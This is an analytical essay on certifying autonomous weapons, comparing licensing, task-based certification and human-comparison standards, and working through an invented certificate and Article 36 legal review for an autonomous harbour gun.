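Scoring a test requires knowing what the system should have done. Tate and colleagues call a mechanism for judging the system's behaviour a "normative oracle". It combines a standard of good and bad behaviour, a way to compare what the system did with that standard, and a result. They liken these to an answer key, a grader and a score.

An oracle can be as simple as a check that a drone's airspeed stays within 3 per cent of its target, or it can be a panel of experts. It does not need to be able to do the system's job, because judging a decision afterwards is often easier than making it. For example, it is easier to see that a vehicle has got stuck than to choose a route across rough ground.

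Testers can score every shot a weapon takes on a range because they know which actors are playing fighters and which are playing farmers. In a real battle they often would not know who was a fighter, which is one reason to be cautious about accreditation through live use. Scoring only the outcome can also mislead. If a weapon fires at an enemy truck because of an odd shadow on the road, it has hit the right target for a reason that will not hold up elsewhere. Testers should therefore also check how the weapon reached its decision, where instruments allow.

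Experienced officers and lawyers may disagree about whether to fire in some recorded scenes, which leaves testers without an agreed answer to judge the weapon against. A cautious authority would exclude such situations from the licence until the experts agree, because otherwise the developers' preferences would in effect decide whether the weapon should fire.

Developers sometimes build an oracle into the finished system as a runtime monitor. Tate and colleagues illustrate the risk with a fault in the Boeing 787. The aircraft's transponder sends data in packets, and an oracle checked whether the packets were correctly aligned. Developers built the oracle into a routine for handling misaligned packets, but they set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing. As a result, they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. If a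 weapon's developers reuse an oracle as a safeguard, they need a new way to test it.

### Widening the licence

The main example in the framework is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route to a target. Suppose testing shows that wind is its greatest problem. Wind pushes the drone off course and makes it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority could license it in stages:

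| Stage | Wind | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| First licence | Light | Flat and open |
| Two separate extensions | Heavier | Flat and open |
| | Light | With obstacles |
| General licence | Heavier | With obstacles |

The separate extensions matter because the two difficulties make each other worse. A drone that drifts two metres in a gust is safe over a field, and a drone that flies accurately can pass two metres from a pole. Neither result shows that a drone can pass the pole in a gust, so the general licence needs its own tests.

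The armed forces could field the drone as soon as a restricted licence covered something useful, and data from its service would then support wider licences. An authority could also license different modes at different times, starting with close human control, and experience in the easier modes could add to confidence in the harder ones. This is a safer way to collect a service record than the one in the Cranfield framework. A person could make every decision to fire while the weapon recorded what it would have chosen, and testers could compare the two before the weapon was allowed to decide. The comparison would not show how the crew behaves once it stops making the decisions, so it could support only part of the later licence.

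Whenever developers change the system, they also have to renew its licence. The same applies when requirements change during development, because an argument for the old design may no longer hold. Systems that keep learning in service would need repeated tests even if nobody deliberately changed them.

Tate and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of few concrete methods for combining the licences of individual parts into a licence for the whole, or for turning ordinary written requirements into standards that a machine can check. They judged that methods in 2016 were insufficient for fielding autonomous systems that could learn. Freezing a model prevents it from changing in service, but it is still difficult to say precisely what the model should do.

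### Task-based certification

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is mainly for independent government test teams, uses some of the same approach. The department accepts that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. This is close to the Cranfield diagnosis.

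It describes task-based certification as "gaining prominence". Testers assess whether the system can perform an essential task in its intended environment, instead of checking individual requirements. They break complicated tasks into smaller ones, build realistic scenarios, and measure things like accuracy, time and safety. The system can then enter service for a few tasks and gain others later, as a human trainee does. Testers withhold certification for any task in which it has not proved trustworthy enough. For example, a weapon might be allowed to find vehicles and report their positions but not to attack them.

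The guidebook therefore keeps the gradual licence and the comparison with human trainees from 2016. It includes assurance cases, which resemble dependability cases, as a separate practice. But its section on task-based certification has only metrics, with no independent model of correct behaviour. This is a real loss for weapons, because a weapon that fires when it should have waited could still score highly for completing tasks quickly. Accuracy can't be measured until somebody defines the correct decision.

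Splitting up tasks also brings back the problem of combining the parts. Suppose a weapon has to detect a vehicle, identify its type, check for civilians and aim, and does each correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81 per cent of the time. But they may not be, because smoke that hides a vehicle's markings also hides the people beside it. Certifying the four tasks separately therefore cannot replace testing the whole engagement.

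The Department of Defense itself acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money, and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective. It also wants the standards to evolve with the technology. This is sensible over several years but would be dangerous during a single programme, because people may be tempted to move the pass mark towards whatever the weapon achieved. The guidebook is not a directive and leaves out organisational roles, so it does not settle who would grant the certificate.

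### The trouble with examining a machine like a person

Licensing and task-based certification both borrow from the way instructors qualify people. London and Danks objected that driving tests rely on human abilities that the tests don't measure, and the same objection applies to both of these methods.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), an essay by Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, describes a test of a deep learning model. Researchers used a simulator to show the model a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, first in normal positions and then in unusual ones. It misidentified the vehicles in the unusual positions. A driving examiner does not need to check whether someone who knows what a bus looks like would recognise one lying on its side. An examiner of weapons would need to check this, even for newer models that may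 do much better on these particular pictures, because overturned vehicles are common on battlefields.

A narrow licence reduces the problem because the model has to generalise less. If the weapon may operate only in daylight over open desert, it does not need to work in a forest at night. However, the people who write the licence choose limits that make sense to people, such as wind, light and terrain. The model may depend on something they never thought to list, like the pattern of a tarpaulin. The weapon could then fail in conditions that its licence allows.

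Testers can run a weapon's frozen model through a million simulated scenes, far more than a soldier could complete, and the result applies to every copy that runs on equivalent equipment, whereas a soldier's result applies only to that soldier. The weapon's test should therefore be much longer than a soldier's and should deliberately search for strange failures. How much a pass shows depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real world.

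### Better than human

Cummings wrote the essay in response to calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The phrase is unclear. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. Cummings doubted that either gives people much real control and proposed "meaningful human certification" instead, using two military disasters to explain why.

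In May 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, the US Air Force dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had failed to catch the mistake.

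On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French, Turkish and Kurdish passengers across the no-fly zone in northern Iraq. The pilots of two US F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a US radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone. Another controller on the same aircraft was talking to the fighters but did not have that information. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

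The embassy was a fixed target, and the staff had time to check it. Cummings argues that in such cases the important human decision is approving the target, and the pilot mostly just carries the weapon to the release point. A Tomahawk cruise missile can do that from more than 1,000 miles away, without fatigue. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks had to identify moving aircraft quickly, with incomplete information. People do this badly under pressure, but Cummings judged in 2019 that computer vision was too unreliable to replace them.

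Cummings proposes two layers of certification. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. At the design layer, the weapon's makers and the armed forces certify that it can identify and engage that target. For moving or unexpected targets, the weapon would have to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at reacting to changes while obeying the rules of engagement. It would also need strong protection against hacking. Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon if it met this standard.

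Cummings proposes that industry share the burden of proof with the military, under international standards that did not yet exist. The proposal would also end the indemnity that protects American weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. This would give manufacturers a financial reason to find faults, which a certificate alone does not provide.

The embassy bombing supports the strategic layer because certifying the weapon's design could not have prevented it. A perfectly accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy. The bombing also shows the layer's weakness, since people approved the target. The Tomahawk is a limited precedent because people choose its target in advance, so its success reveals little about whether a trained model can choose well.

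The Black Hawk case illustrates the problem better. A better recognition system might have identified the helicopters correctly, but if it had relied on the same controllers for information about friendly flights, their mistake would have misled it too. A fair test would have to include the radios, the controllers and the quality of the information they pass on. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* goes further and rejects any direct comparison between a machine's reliability and a person's.

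Even a fair comparison could miss a serious defect. Suppose a weapon makes half as many mistakes as soldiers do, but most of its mistakes involve tractors. Farmers could then be in more danger than before, even though there are fewer mistakes overall. A hundred munitions with the same model might also all misread the same tractor in the same way, which a hundred soldiers would not do. Certifiers should therefore compare results for each kind of person and object at risk, as well as the total.

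These methods also need a human score for comparison. The Department of Defense recommends human performance standards as benchmarks for autonomous systems, but warns that relevant standards may not exist and that some depend on subjective expert judgement. Its tools for applying these benchmarks were still in development in September 2025. Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to prove a machine better than a person at a complex, safety-critical task.

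### Choosing a method

The proposals differ in how much they rely on examining how developers built the system, as software certification does, versus watching it perform, as instructors do with human operators.

| Method | What it asks for | Who would do the work | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to operate itself safely | Assurance of everything from computations to effects on society, then good service | Specialists in AI and data, working alongside the existing authorities | Who the specialists are, and how much good service is enough |
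| Evidence-based licensing | Dependability cases and tests against an independent standard, for stated missions and conditions | Developers and testers, with a controlling authority to grant the licence | How to combine evidence about parts, and who sets the standard for disputed decisions |
| Task-based certification | Measured performance of essential tasks in realistic scenarios | Mainly government test teams | Who grants the certificate, and what counts as correct in a hard case |
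| Meaningful human certification | Human approval of targets, and performance significantly better than people's | Manufacturers and armed forces, under international standards | Which people to compare with, and how to prove the difference |

Licensing is the best starting point for a certificate because it combines both kinds of evidence and sets limits on the permission. The Cranfield layers are more useful for finding gaps in the licence, particularly those involving outsiders and data. Beating human performance is a sensible minimum for decisions that people now make, but it should not be enough alone.

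These methods still need an organisation with the right skills to carry them out. In a later document, the Institute for Defense Analyses identified American bodies, such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group, that already operate more or less as certifiers. Their work was poorly integrated with development and other testing. In Britain, either the equipment and training authorities or a new body would have to employ data scientists. They would have to join early, because once the design is complete it is too late to ask for the instruments that show how the model reached its answers.

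For the patrol boat, the first licence might let the model pick out possible attackers while an operator makes every decision to fire. A later licence might let the boat fire by itself at explosive drone boats, but only by day and in a zone closed to other traffic. The authority could then consider extending the licence to darkness and to nearby civilian traffic separately, before allowing both together. It might never license the boat to attack crewed vessels in an open harbour, because experts watching the recordings may be unable to agree whether the people aboard are attackers, smugglers or fishermen who have missed a warning.

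## Stating what the certificate claims, and where it holds

Every stage of a weapon's licence needs a written, testable claim. "The weapon is safe" is not testable, because a weapon is meant to do harm and the sentence leaves out where, when and at what it may fire. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. The AI Now Institute, where both work, also holds that nobody can usefully assess military AI in the abstract.

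Suppose a navy wants to put a gun on the shore of a naval harbour to stop explosive uncrewed boats. Buoys mark a zone extending 1,000 metres from the gun, where it may fire without anyone's approval. The gun must stop the boats before they come within 300 metres. They approach at 40 knots, about 21 metres a second, which gives the gun 34 seconds. Each year, two hostile boats and 2,000 harmless craft, such as yachts, fishing boats and jet skis, enter the zone.

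An accuracy figure means little without the number of craft the gun will meet. A gun that judged 99.9 per cent of harmless craft correctly would still fire on two of them every year, which is as many as the hostile boats it is there to stop.

### Safe for whom

The claim has to name the people it protects. For the harbour gun, these include the navy's own personnel, among them the technicians who clear a jam. Bain makes a similar point about uncrewed vessels, where the standards that protect life apply again whenever a maintainer or loader comes aboard. The protected people also include bystanders, such as fishermen and people on the far shore, and anyone else the law of war protects from attack, such as medical staff or an enemy who has surrendered.

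The claim cannot cover the safety of the lawful target. Here the target is a boat with nobody in it. This makes the gun much easier to certify than a weapon that attacks people, because an empty boat cannot surrender or have wounded people aboard.

It is easy to leave people out by accident. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used data from nearby cell towers to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect. It did not account for people whose phones were switched off or children who had none. A harbour gun that recognised harmless craft by their radio transponders would make a similar mistake with kayaks, which usually don't carry them.

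The navy's own people want the gun to stop hostile boats without shooting them. A gun that never fired would not endanger fishermen, but it would not protect the sailors in the harbour either. The certificate should therefore give separate figures for wrongful engagements, in which the gun fires at something the certificate does not allow, and for hostile boats that get through. If the two were combined into a single score, a good result on one could hide a bad result on the other.

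### The parts of safe conduct

Test teams for the Department of Defense break a top-level claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for concrete evidence to support it. The department warns that this often goes wrong when the claim is about behaviour. In its example, engineers write requirements for a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. One requirement forbids the arm to touch objects, and another requires it to grasp the tool, which is an object. Listing the things to avoid doesn't help much, because the list can't include everything that might turn up. Other teams delete every requirement about behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with almost nothing to work from.

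The rules "never fire on a harmless craft" and "stop every hostile boat" conflict in the same way whenever the gun cannot classify a craft as harmless or hostile. The claim has to specify which rule takes priority. For the harbour gun, safe conduct has five parts.

The certificate's claim is that the gun fires only at permitted targets. The claim must define those targets by properties the gun's sensors can detect. The sensors can measure speed and course, and may be able to detect whether anyone is aboard, but they cannot detect hostility.

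The certificate claims that the gun holds fire when in doubt. Testers need to be able to recreate that doubt, so the claim should list the events that cause it, such as the radar and camera disagreeing or a tarpaulin hiding the driver's seat. An attacker could exploit this caution by putting a dummy at the wheel of a boat, and the gun would hold fire as the boat approached until a person intervened.

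The certificate claims that the gun stays within its limits. These limits have to cover where the rounds land as well as where the target is, because a round that misses a boat at 900 metres will continue past the buoys. If it hits a ferry, that is not strictly a wrongful engagement, since the gun fired at a permitted target, so the claim has to cover such a hit separately.

A certificate that claims the gun will stop firing when ordered to should state who can give the order and how quickly the gun must respond. The order cannot stop rounds already in the air.

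The system fails to a safe state. For the gun, this means it stops firing and points its barrel somewhere harmless. But the harbour is then undefended, so the gun must also raise the alarm.

### What the certificate excludes

Operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, times, targets, weather and other conditions in which the certificate holds. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, recommends in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that early uses of machine learning keep the trained model fixed and stay within a defined domain. The harbour gun is neither an aircraft nor a vessel, so its certifier would use the air and maritime rules mainly as models.

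A limit is useful only if the gun or its crew can tell when they have crossed it. For example, "at least two kilometres on the harbour's visibility meter" is a better limit than "good visibility", which crew members could interpret differently.

Baker and Balfour explain that every vessel has a concept of use, a document that describes what it is for. A good one also states what the vessel is not for, and certifiers emphasize this far more when the vessel is autonomous. The certificate of a Type 23 frigate can allow it to carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots, in any sea state on the usual scale, on military operations in general. APAC24's certificate for uncrewed operation covered only experiments in a set area.

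The frigate's certificate can be broad because its crew fills in what it leaves out. The Department of Defense observes that plans for using equipment traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them. A frigate's crew doesn't need written instructions not to fire on a sailing race, but someone has to write that limit down for an autonomous gun.

No list of exclusions can be complete, so the certificate should forbid whatever it does not expressly allow. A list of the uses that operators will be tempted to try is still worth including. A commander who has watched the gun stop three boats may want to use it against a crewed speedboat or move the buoys out by 500 metres, and the list shows that nobody has tested either. Testers can also use the list to check that the gun will not fire in those cases.

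British maritime rules can allow activity outside the limits, but only in exceptional circumstances that require the delivery of a "Defence Task", according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA02 DMR Compliance Matrix 2024*. During a large attack, a commander might reasonably decide to use the gun in fog. The evidence behind the certificate would not support that decision, and the commander should know this beforehand.

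### The harbour gun's certificate

The figures below are invented, but a real certificate would need an equivalent for each of them.

When a qualified officer has switched the gun to autonomous mode and all its operating limits hold, it is safe enough for the navy's personnel, for bystanders and for anyone else whom the law of war protects. In particular:

1. It fires only at craft that fit the description of a target in its operating limits.
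2. It holds fire if its radar and camera disagree about a craft, or if it cannot rule out that someone is aboard. This takes priority over stopping the boat.
3. It fires at no more than 1 in 100,000 of the harmless craft that enter the zone.
4. It stops at least 19 out of 20 hostile boats before they come within 300 metres.
5. It ceases fire within one second of a stop order from the control room or the gun position.
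6. If it develops a fault, loses its link to the control room or leaves its limits, it ceases fire within one second, turns its barrel to a safe bearing and sounds an alarm.

| Subject | The certificate holds when | The gun will not |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The target is inside the marked zone, within 1,000 m of the gun | Fire beyond the buoys, or at a boat that has turned back |
| Line of fire | No other craft or land lies where a missed round could come down | Fire towards the ferry route or the far shore |
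| Target | The craft is uncrewed, on the surface, and heading for the harbour at 30 knots or more | Fire at crewed craft, swimmers, aircraft or people ashore, even hostile ones |
| Number | No more than three such craft are in the zone | Continue unaided when a fourth appears |
| Weather | Visibility is at least 2 km and waves are under 1 m | Fire unaided in fog or a storm |
| People | A supervisor is on watch and sentries are ready to take over | Run unattended |
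| Software | The gun runs the frozen model that the testers examined | Learn in service, or accept new kinds of target from its operators |

The first two items are rules for correct behaviour, and the third limits how often the gun may make a mistake with harmless craft. The certificate needs this limit because the model's first mistake would otherwise make it false, but testers can only check the limit if the rules define what counts as a mistake.

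### Four standards and four verdicts

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a choice, and a different standard could lead to a different figure. Suppose trials show that the gun fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless craft, or one every five years, and lets through 1 in 20 hostile boats, or one every ten years. Whether those rates are good enough depends on the standard used.

ALARP sets no fixed rate, but it requires the navy to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. Suppose a siren and floodlights costing £200,000 would turn back half the harmless craft before they reached the zone. Over twenty years, this would prevent about two wrongful engagements. The cost is not grossly disproportionate to the lives of the people in two boats, so the gun fails the test until the navy installs the siren and floodlights. The navy must also explain why an operator does not approve each shot, since 34 seconds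 might be long enough to decide about one boat, though not three. Even after meeting these requirements, the gun could fire on a harmless craft once every ten years, so British duty holders must also show that the risk is tolerable.

Another standard compares the gun with whatever it replaces. The Military Aviation Authority says that where AI replaces software, human decisions or both, developers must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The UK Ministry of Defence has a similar principle for autonomous vessels, which must meet the intent of a rule at least as well as a crewed vessel would. The ministry also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so matching a crewed vessel is not enough.

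Suppose the gun replaces sentries who had machine guns and a guard boat for hailing strangers. The sentries fire on 1 in 20,000 harmless craft, or one every ten years, and let through one hostile boat in four, or one every two years. If a wrongful engagement kills two people and a boat that gets through kills ten, the sentries' mistakes kill an average of 5.2 people a year and the gun's kill 1.4. The notice doesn't define "globally", but if it refers to total deaths, the gun easily passes. But the gun also doubles the danger to harmless craft, so a fisherman could fairly complain that the navy had made its sailors safer by putting him at greater risk.

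This standard also needs a record of how the old arrangement performed. Unlike an aircraft's flight control software, sentries probably have no written performance targets. If they have never fired on a harmless boat, nobody knows whether that is due to skill or luck.

A third possibility is to require the gun to do better than a trained human. If a lone gunner with the gun's own screen and the same 34 seconds would fire on 1 in 4,000 harmless craft and miss one hostile boat in five, the gun is better on both measures. The sentries did better than this lone gunner at sparing harmless craft because the guard boat's crew could talk to strangers. The result therefore depends on whether the certifier compares the gun with one person or with a team.

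Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure altogether. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so it should be treated like other safety-critical technology, even when it takes over a human job. They also cite research finding that developers of driverless cars had used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable software. This is a good reason not to rely on the comparison alone, but it is still useful to know when a gun performs worse than the people it would replace.

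The last standard is a fixed maximum rate. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the mathematical study of risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk they accept in everyday life. This is a limit on individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people.

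Suppose a fisherman strays into the zone ten times a year, and that the gun always kills when it fires. If his chance of being fired on is 1 in 10,000 per visit, his risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times Starr's limit. To meet the limit, the gun must fire on no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless craft, which is the figure in its certificate. With 2,000 craft a year, that rate means an average of one wrongful engagement every fifty years.

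Safety integrity levels, which Barker and colleagues would apply to autonomous vessels, also use fixed rates. In Khlaaf and Myers West's table, a level 1 safeguard fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and a level 4 safeguard at most 0.01 per cent. The harbour gun misses 5 per cent of hostile boats, so it would be at level 1. That rating doesn't measure how often the gun fires on fishermen. When a factory's emergency stop trips by mistake, the factory loses an hour's production, but when a gun fires by mistake, someone may die. A certifier who sees a safety integrity level for a weapon should ask which kind of failure it measures.

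| Standard | What the certifier compares the gun with | Verdict on the harbour gun |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | The same gun with every reasonable precaution | Fails until the navy adds the siren and floodlights |
| Globally at least equivalent | The sentries and their guard boat | Passes on total deaths, fails on harmless craft |
| Better than a trained human | One gunner at the same screen | Passes |
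| Fixed maximum rate | 1 in 100,000 harmless craft | Fails by a factor of ten |

A sound certificate would set a fixed maximum risk to protect bystanders, who gain little from the gun and have not agreed to the risk. Below that maximum, it would require the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It would also compare the gun with the old arrangement to check that the navy's own people are no worse off.

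This combination would rule out using the gun all year round, but the navy could narrow the operating limits without changing the software. Suppose it used autonomous mode only during alerts covering a tenth of the year, and left the sentries in charge the rest of the time. The gun would meet about 200 harmless craft a year and fire on one every fifty years. The fisherman would stray into the active zone about once a year, which would bring his risk from the gun down to Starr's limit. The certificate could then allow a rate of 1 in 10,000, if it also made the alert one of the operating limits. If most attacks came during alerts, the sailors would keep most of the benefit.

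### Too strict or too lax?

Baker and Balfour ask whether certifiers' distrust of autonomous boats leads them to hold those boats to a higher standard than crewed ones. APAC24's procedures for remote control with people aboard required someone on the boat to press the emergency stop. That person might be injured or fall overboard, so two people had to be aboard to watch a boat that was meant to keep people out of danger.

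Baker and Balfour attribute the distrust mainly to lack of experience. The rules for crewed ships draw on thousands of accidents over hundreds of years, and uncrewed boats have no such record. The Navy has also become more cautious, partly because it now counts damage to its reputation as a risk. Baker and Balfour would let experimental boats take more risks in controlled areas, since losing an empty boat need not hurt anyone. They want minimum benchmarks that depend on a vessel's size and purpose, but they do not want fixed rules to replace engineering judgement.

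Bain, writing as a certifier, says that the Naval Authority can adapt or remove a requirement that seems unnecessary, and that standards may change where there is no risk to life. But a vessel that endangers other mariners must follow the collision regulations, and a competent coxswain must watch over it. This strictness is reasonable because the other mariners did not agree to the risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West see the opposite danger, arguing that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations are using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI. In their view, these groups are also deciding how much risk is acceptable, when elected bodies and the public should decide. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk.

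A safety case should show that a system meets a threshold derived from what society will tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West object, in part, that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the term for a process that produces the threshold itself. A duty holder who sees the familiar term may then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". Likewise, if a weapon's supplier chose the threshold, the safety case has not shown that the weapon is safe enough, however good the evidence is.

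The AI Now Institute goes further and sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is adequate evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on thresholds could take years or decades. A navy whose harbour is under attack will not wait that long, so a duty holder or minister will have to set an interim threshold.

The two sides mostly examine different systems. Baker and Balfour sought a certificate for a small boat whose main hazard was a collision. Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on large general-purpose models that armed forces use for intelligence and targeting, and they rely mostly on company policies, official statements and press reports. Their evidence shows pressure on safety standards more clearly than it shows that standards have declined. Certifiers could easily be too strict with the boat while other officials are too lenient with the targeting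 software.

Demanding more evidence is different from setting a stricter limit on harm. Certifiers already know a lot about crewed boats, so they need more new evidence about an autonomous one to be equally confident that it meets the same limit. Asking for that evidence is not a double standard, but rejecting an autonomous boat for a level of harm they accept from a crewed one is.

The harbour's sentries would fail the fixed maximum too. They fire on 1 in 20,000 harmless craft, five times the rate the gun's certificate allows. If the navy rejects the gun for failing the maximum but keeps the sentries, it is applying the double standard that Baker and Balfour describe, and on the invented figures nearly four more people die each year. The navy might still have a good reason, for example that a fault in the gun's model would be repeated in every harbour that installed the gun. It should write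 that reason into the safety case, and should also look for ways to make the sentries safer.

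## Legal review of a weapon that selects its own targets

The harbour gun could meet every figure in its certificate and still be illegal to use, because a duty holder who decides that a risk is tolerable cannot waive international law.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has the same two parts as the British certificates. Weapons law covers the equipment. It bans some weapons by name, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently, and any weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a particular military target. Targeting law covers the people who use the weapon, and limits whom and what they may attack. A rifle is acceptable under weapons law because a soldier can aim it. The lawyer who reviews the rifle does not have to predict whether the soldier will shoot a combatant or a farmer, because targeting law covers that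 choice.

With an autonomous weapon, compliance with targeting law depends partly on the equipment. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), a submission from Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty rule on legal reviews, quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as saying that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The officer who switches on the harbour gun knows what kind of boat it will fire at, but not which boat or when. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether how the gun selects targets would let that officer obey targeting law.

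The gun has no legal duties. In the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), governments provisionally agreed that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A requirement that "the gun complies with the law" is therefore meaningless. A useful requirement describes behavior the officer can rely on when deciding whether to switch the gun on.

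### Three rules as requirements

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three main rules of targeting law most fully. Its targeting articles mainly cover attacks that may affect people on land, so at sea the rules bind states largely as customary law.

| Rule | What testers can check | What commanders settle through the operating limits | What resists both |
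|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives | The gun fires only at craft that match its target description, and holds fire when in doubt | Keeping civilian craft that match the description out of the zone | What the people aboard a craft intend |
| Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | The gun detects people and craft that its fire could harm | How much civilian harm to accept, which can be none | Weighing lives against military advantage as a battle changes |
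| Precautions: take feasible care to spare civilians | The gun checks each target with two sensors and stops when ordered | When to use the gun, how to warn local sailors, and whether a person approves each shot | What is feasible at a given moment |

Distinction is harder to test than it looks because the gun's target description is not the legal definition. Legally, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The gun detects only that a craft is uncrewed and heading for the harbour at 30 knots or more, not whether it meets either legal condition. Such a craft will usually be an enemy weapon, but it could be a civilian speedboat whose driver has fallen overboard. The gun would destroy the speedboat, and the testers would score the shot as correct. A reviewer should ask the developers for a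 list of civilian objects that match the description. Commanders can then guard against some of these mistakes, for example by closing the approaches to fast civilian craft during an alert.

Proportionality is harder because nobody can measure "excessive". Stopping a hostile boat matters more when a submarine with a hundred people aboard is in the harbour than when the quay is empty, and the gun has no information about which is the case. Its operating limits avoid the problem by allowing no expected civilian harm. The gun holds fire if any other craft, even a single kayak, is where a missed round could land. It does so even when a commander could lawfully decide that saving the submarine justified the risk. The commander would have to take control of the gun to act on that decision.

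A legal review should find two gaps in the limit on the line of fire. First, the limit covers rounds that miss, but not the explosion that a hit could cause. A hostile boat may carry several hundred kilograms of explosive, and hitting it could kill the crew of a yacht 50 metres away. Second, the limit mentions other craft and land, but not people in the water. The certificate needs a minimum clear distance around the target and a rule about swimmers.

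The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful. The siren and floodlights that the navy needed under ALARP would help meet the duty to warn. When Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. As under ALARP, the navy must also explain why an operator does not approve each shot. Testers can measure how long operators need to approve a shot, but commanders have to judge whether waiting is practicable during a particular attack.

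### A stray fishing boat and a surrendering crew

Suppose a fishing boat with two people aboard strays into the zone at six knots. The gun should hold fire because the boat is both slow and crewed. If the model makes a mistake and the gun fires, the deaths alone do not show that the officer who switched it on broke the law. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, and sets no permitted rate of mistakes. An officer who stayed within the operating limits and had sound evidence for the figure of 1 in 100,000 has a strong defence. That defence would be much weaker if the officer knew that the fishing fleet was due home that night, or that nobody had tested the gun in the dark.

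The law also forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, or who are defenceless because of wounds or shipwreck, as long as they do not fight on or try to escape. The harbour gun can mostly obey this rule without recognising a surrender, because it may not attack slow, crewed boats. This protects the crew of an enemy speedboat who cut the engine and raise their hands.

The gun's limits work less well if the crew jump overboard and leave the throttle open. The empty boat is still a lawful target, heading for the harbour at 35 knots, but its crew are in the water behind it, where missed rounds will land. A camera may not pick out a head among the waves at 800 metres. It would be safer to require the gun to alert the sentries and hold fire on any craft that has had someone aboard at any time since the gun first detected it. Testers can check whether the gun does this. An attacker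 could exploit the rule by sending a driver who jumps out at the last moment, so the sentries must be ready to fire.

If the navy wanted the gun to attack crewed speedboats, it would then have to deal with surrender. Testers could require the gun to cease fire when a boat stops or turns away, but that rule could miss a man who raises his hands while another keeps steering, or an unconscious crew that can't signal at all. Someone has to interpret what the people aboard are doing, and no operating limit can settle this in advance, so the navy should leave crewed boats to the sentries.

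### The Article 36 review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so the review should start long before anyone signs a certificate. At the concept stage, lawyers might reject crewed speedboats as targets. During development, they might ask for trials with swimmers in the water. Before the gun enters service, they would decide whether its use is lawful and under what conditions. If the lawyers waited until the end, the developers might already have trained the model on the wrong description of a target.

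Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. The harbour gun fires ordinary ammunition, so most of their work would concern its choice of targets. They need the following from the safety case:

1. The target description in terms of what the sensors measure, with a list of civilian objects that could match it.
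2. Error rates for each kind of protected person and object, in the conditions that the operating limits allow.
3. Where the rounds land, and how far the target's explosion could reach.
4. What the gun does when in doubt, and how quickly it stops.
5. How the gun or its crew can tell that an operating limit no longer holds.
6. What the officer who activates the gun will know about its weaknesses.
7. The exact versions of the model, sensors and ammunition that the testers examined.

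A lawyer given only an overall accuracy figure could not tell whether the weapon had mistaken buoys or children in dinghies for targets. The lawyer's conclusion should repeat the operating limits, since it depends on them. Neither the safety evidence nor the legal review would then support a commander who used the gun in fog during an emergency.

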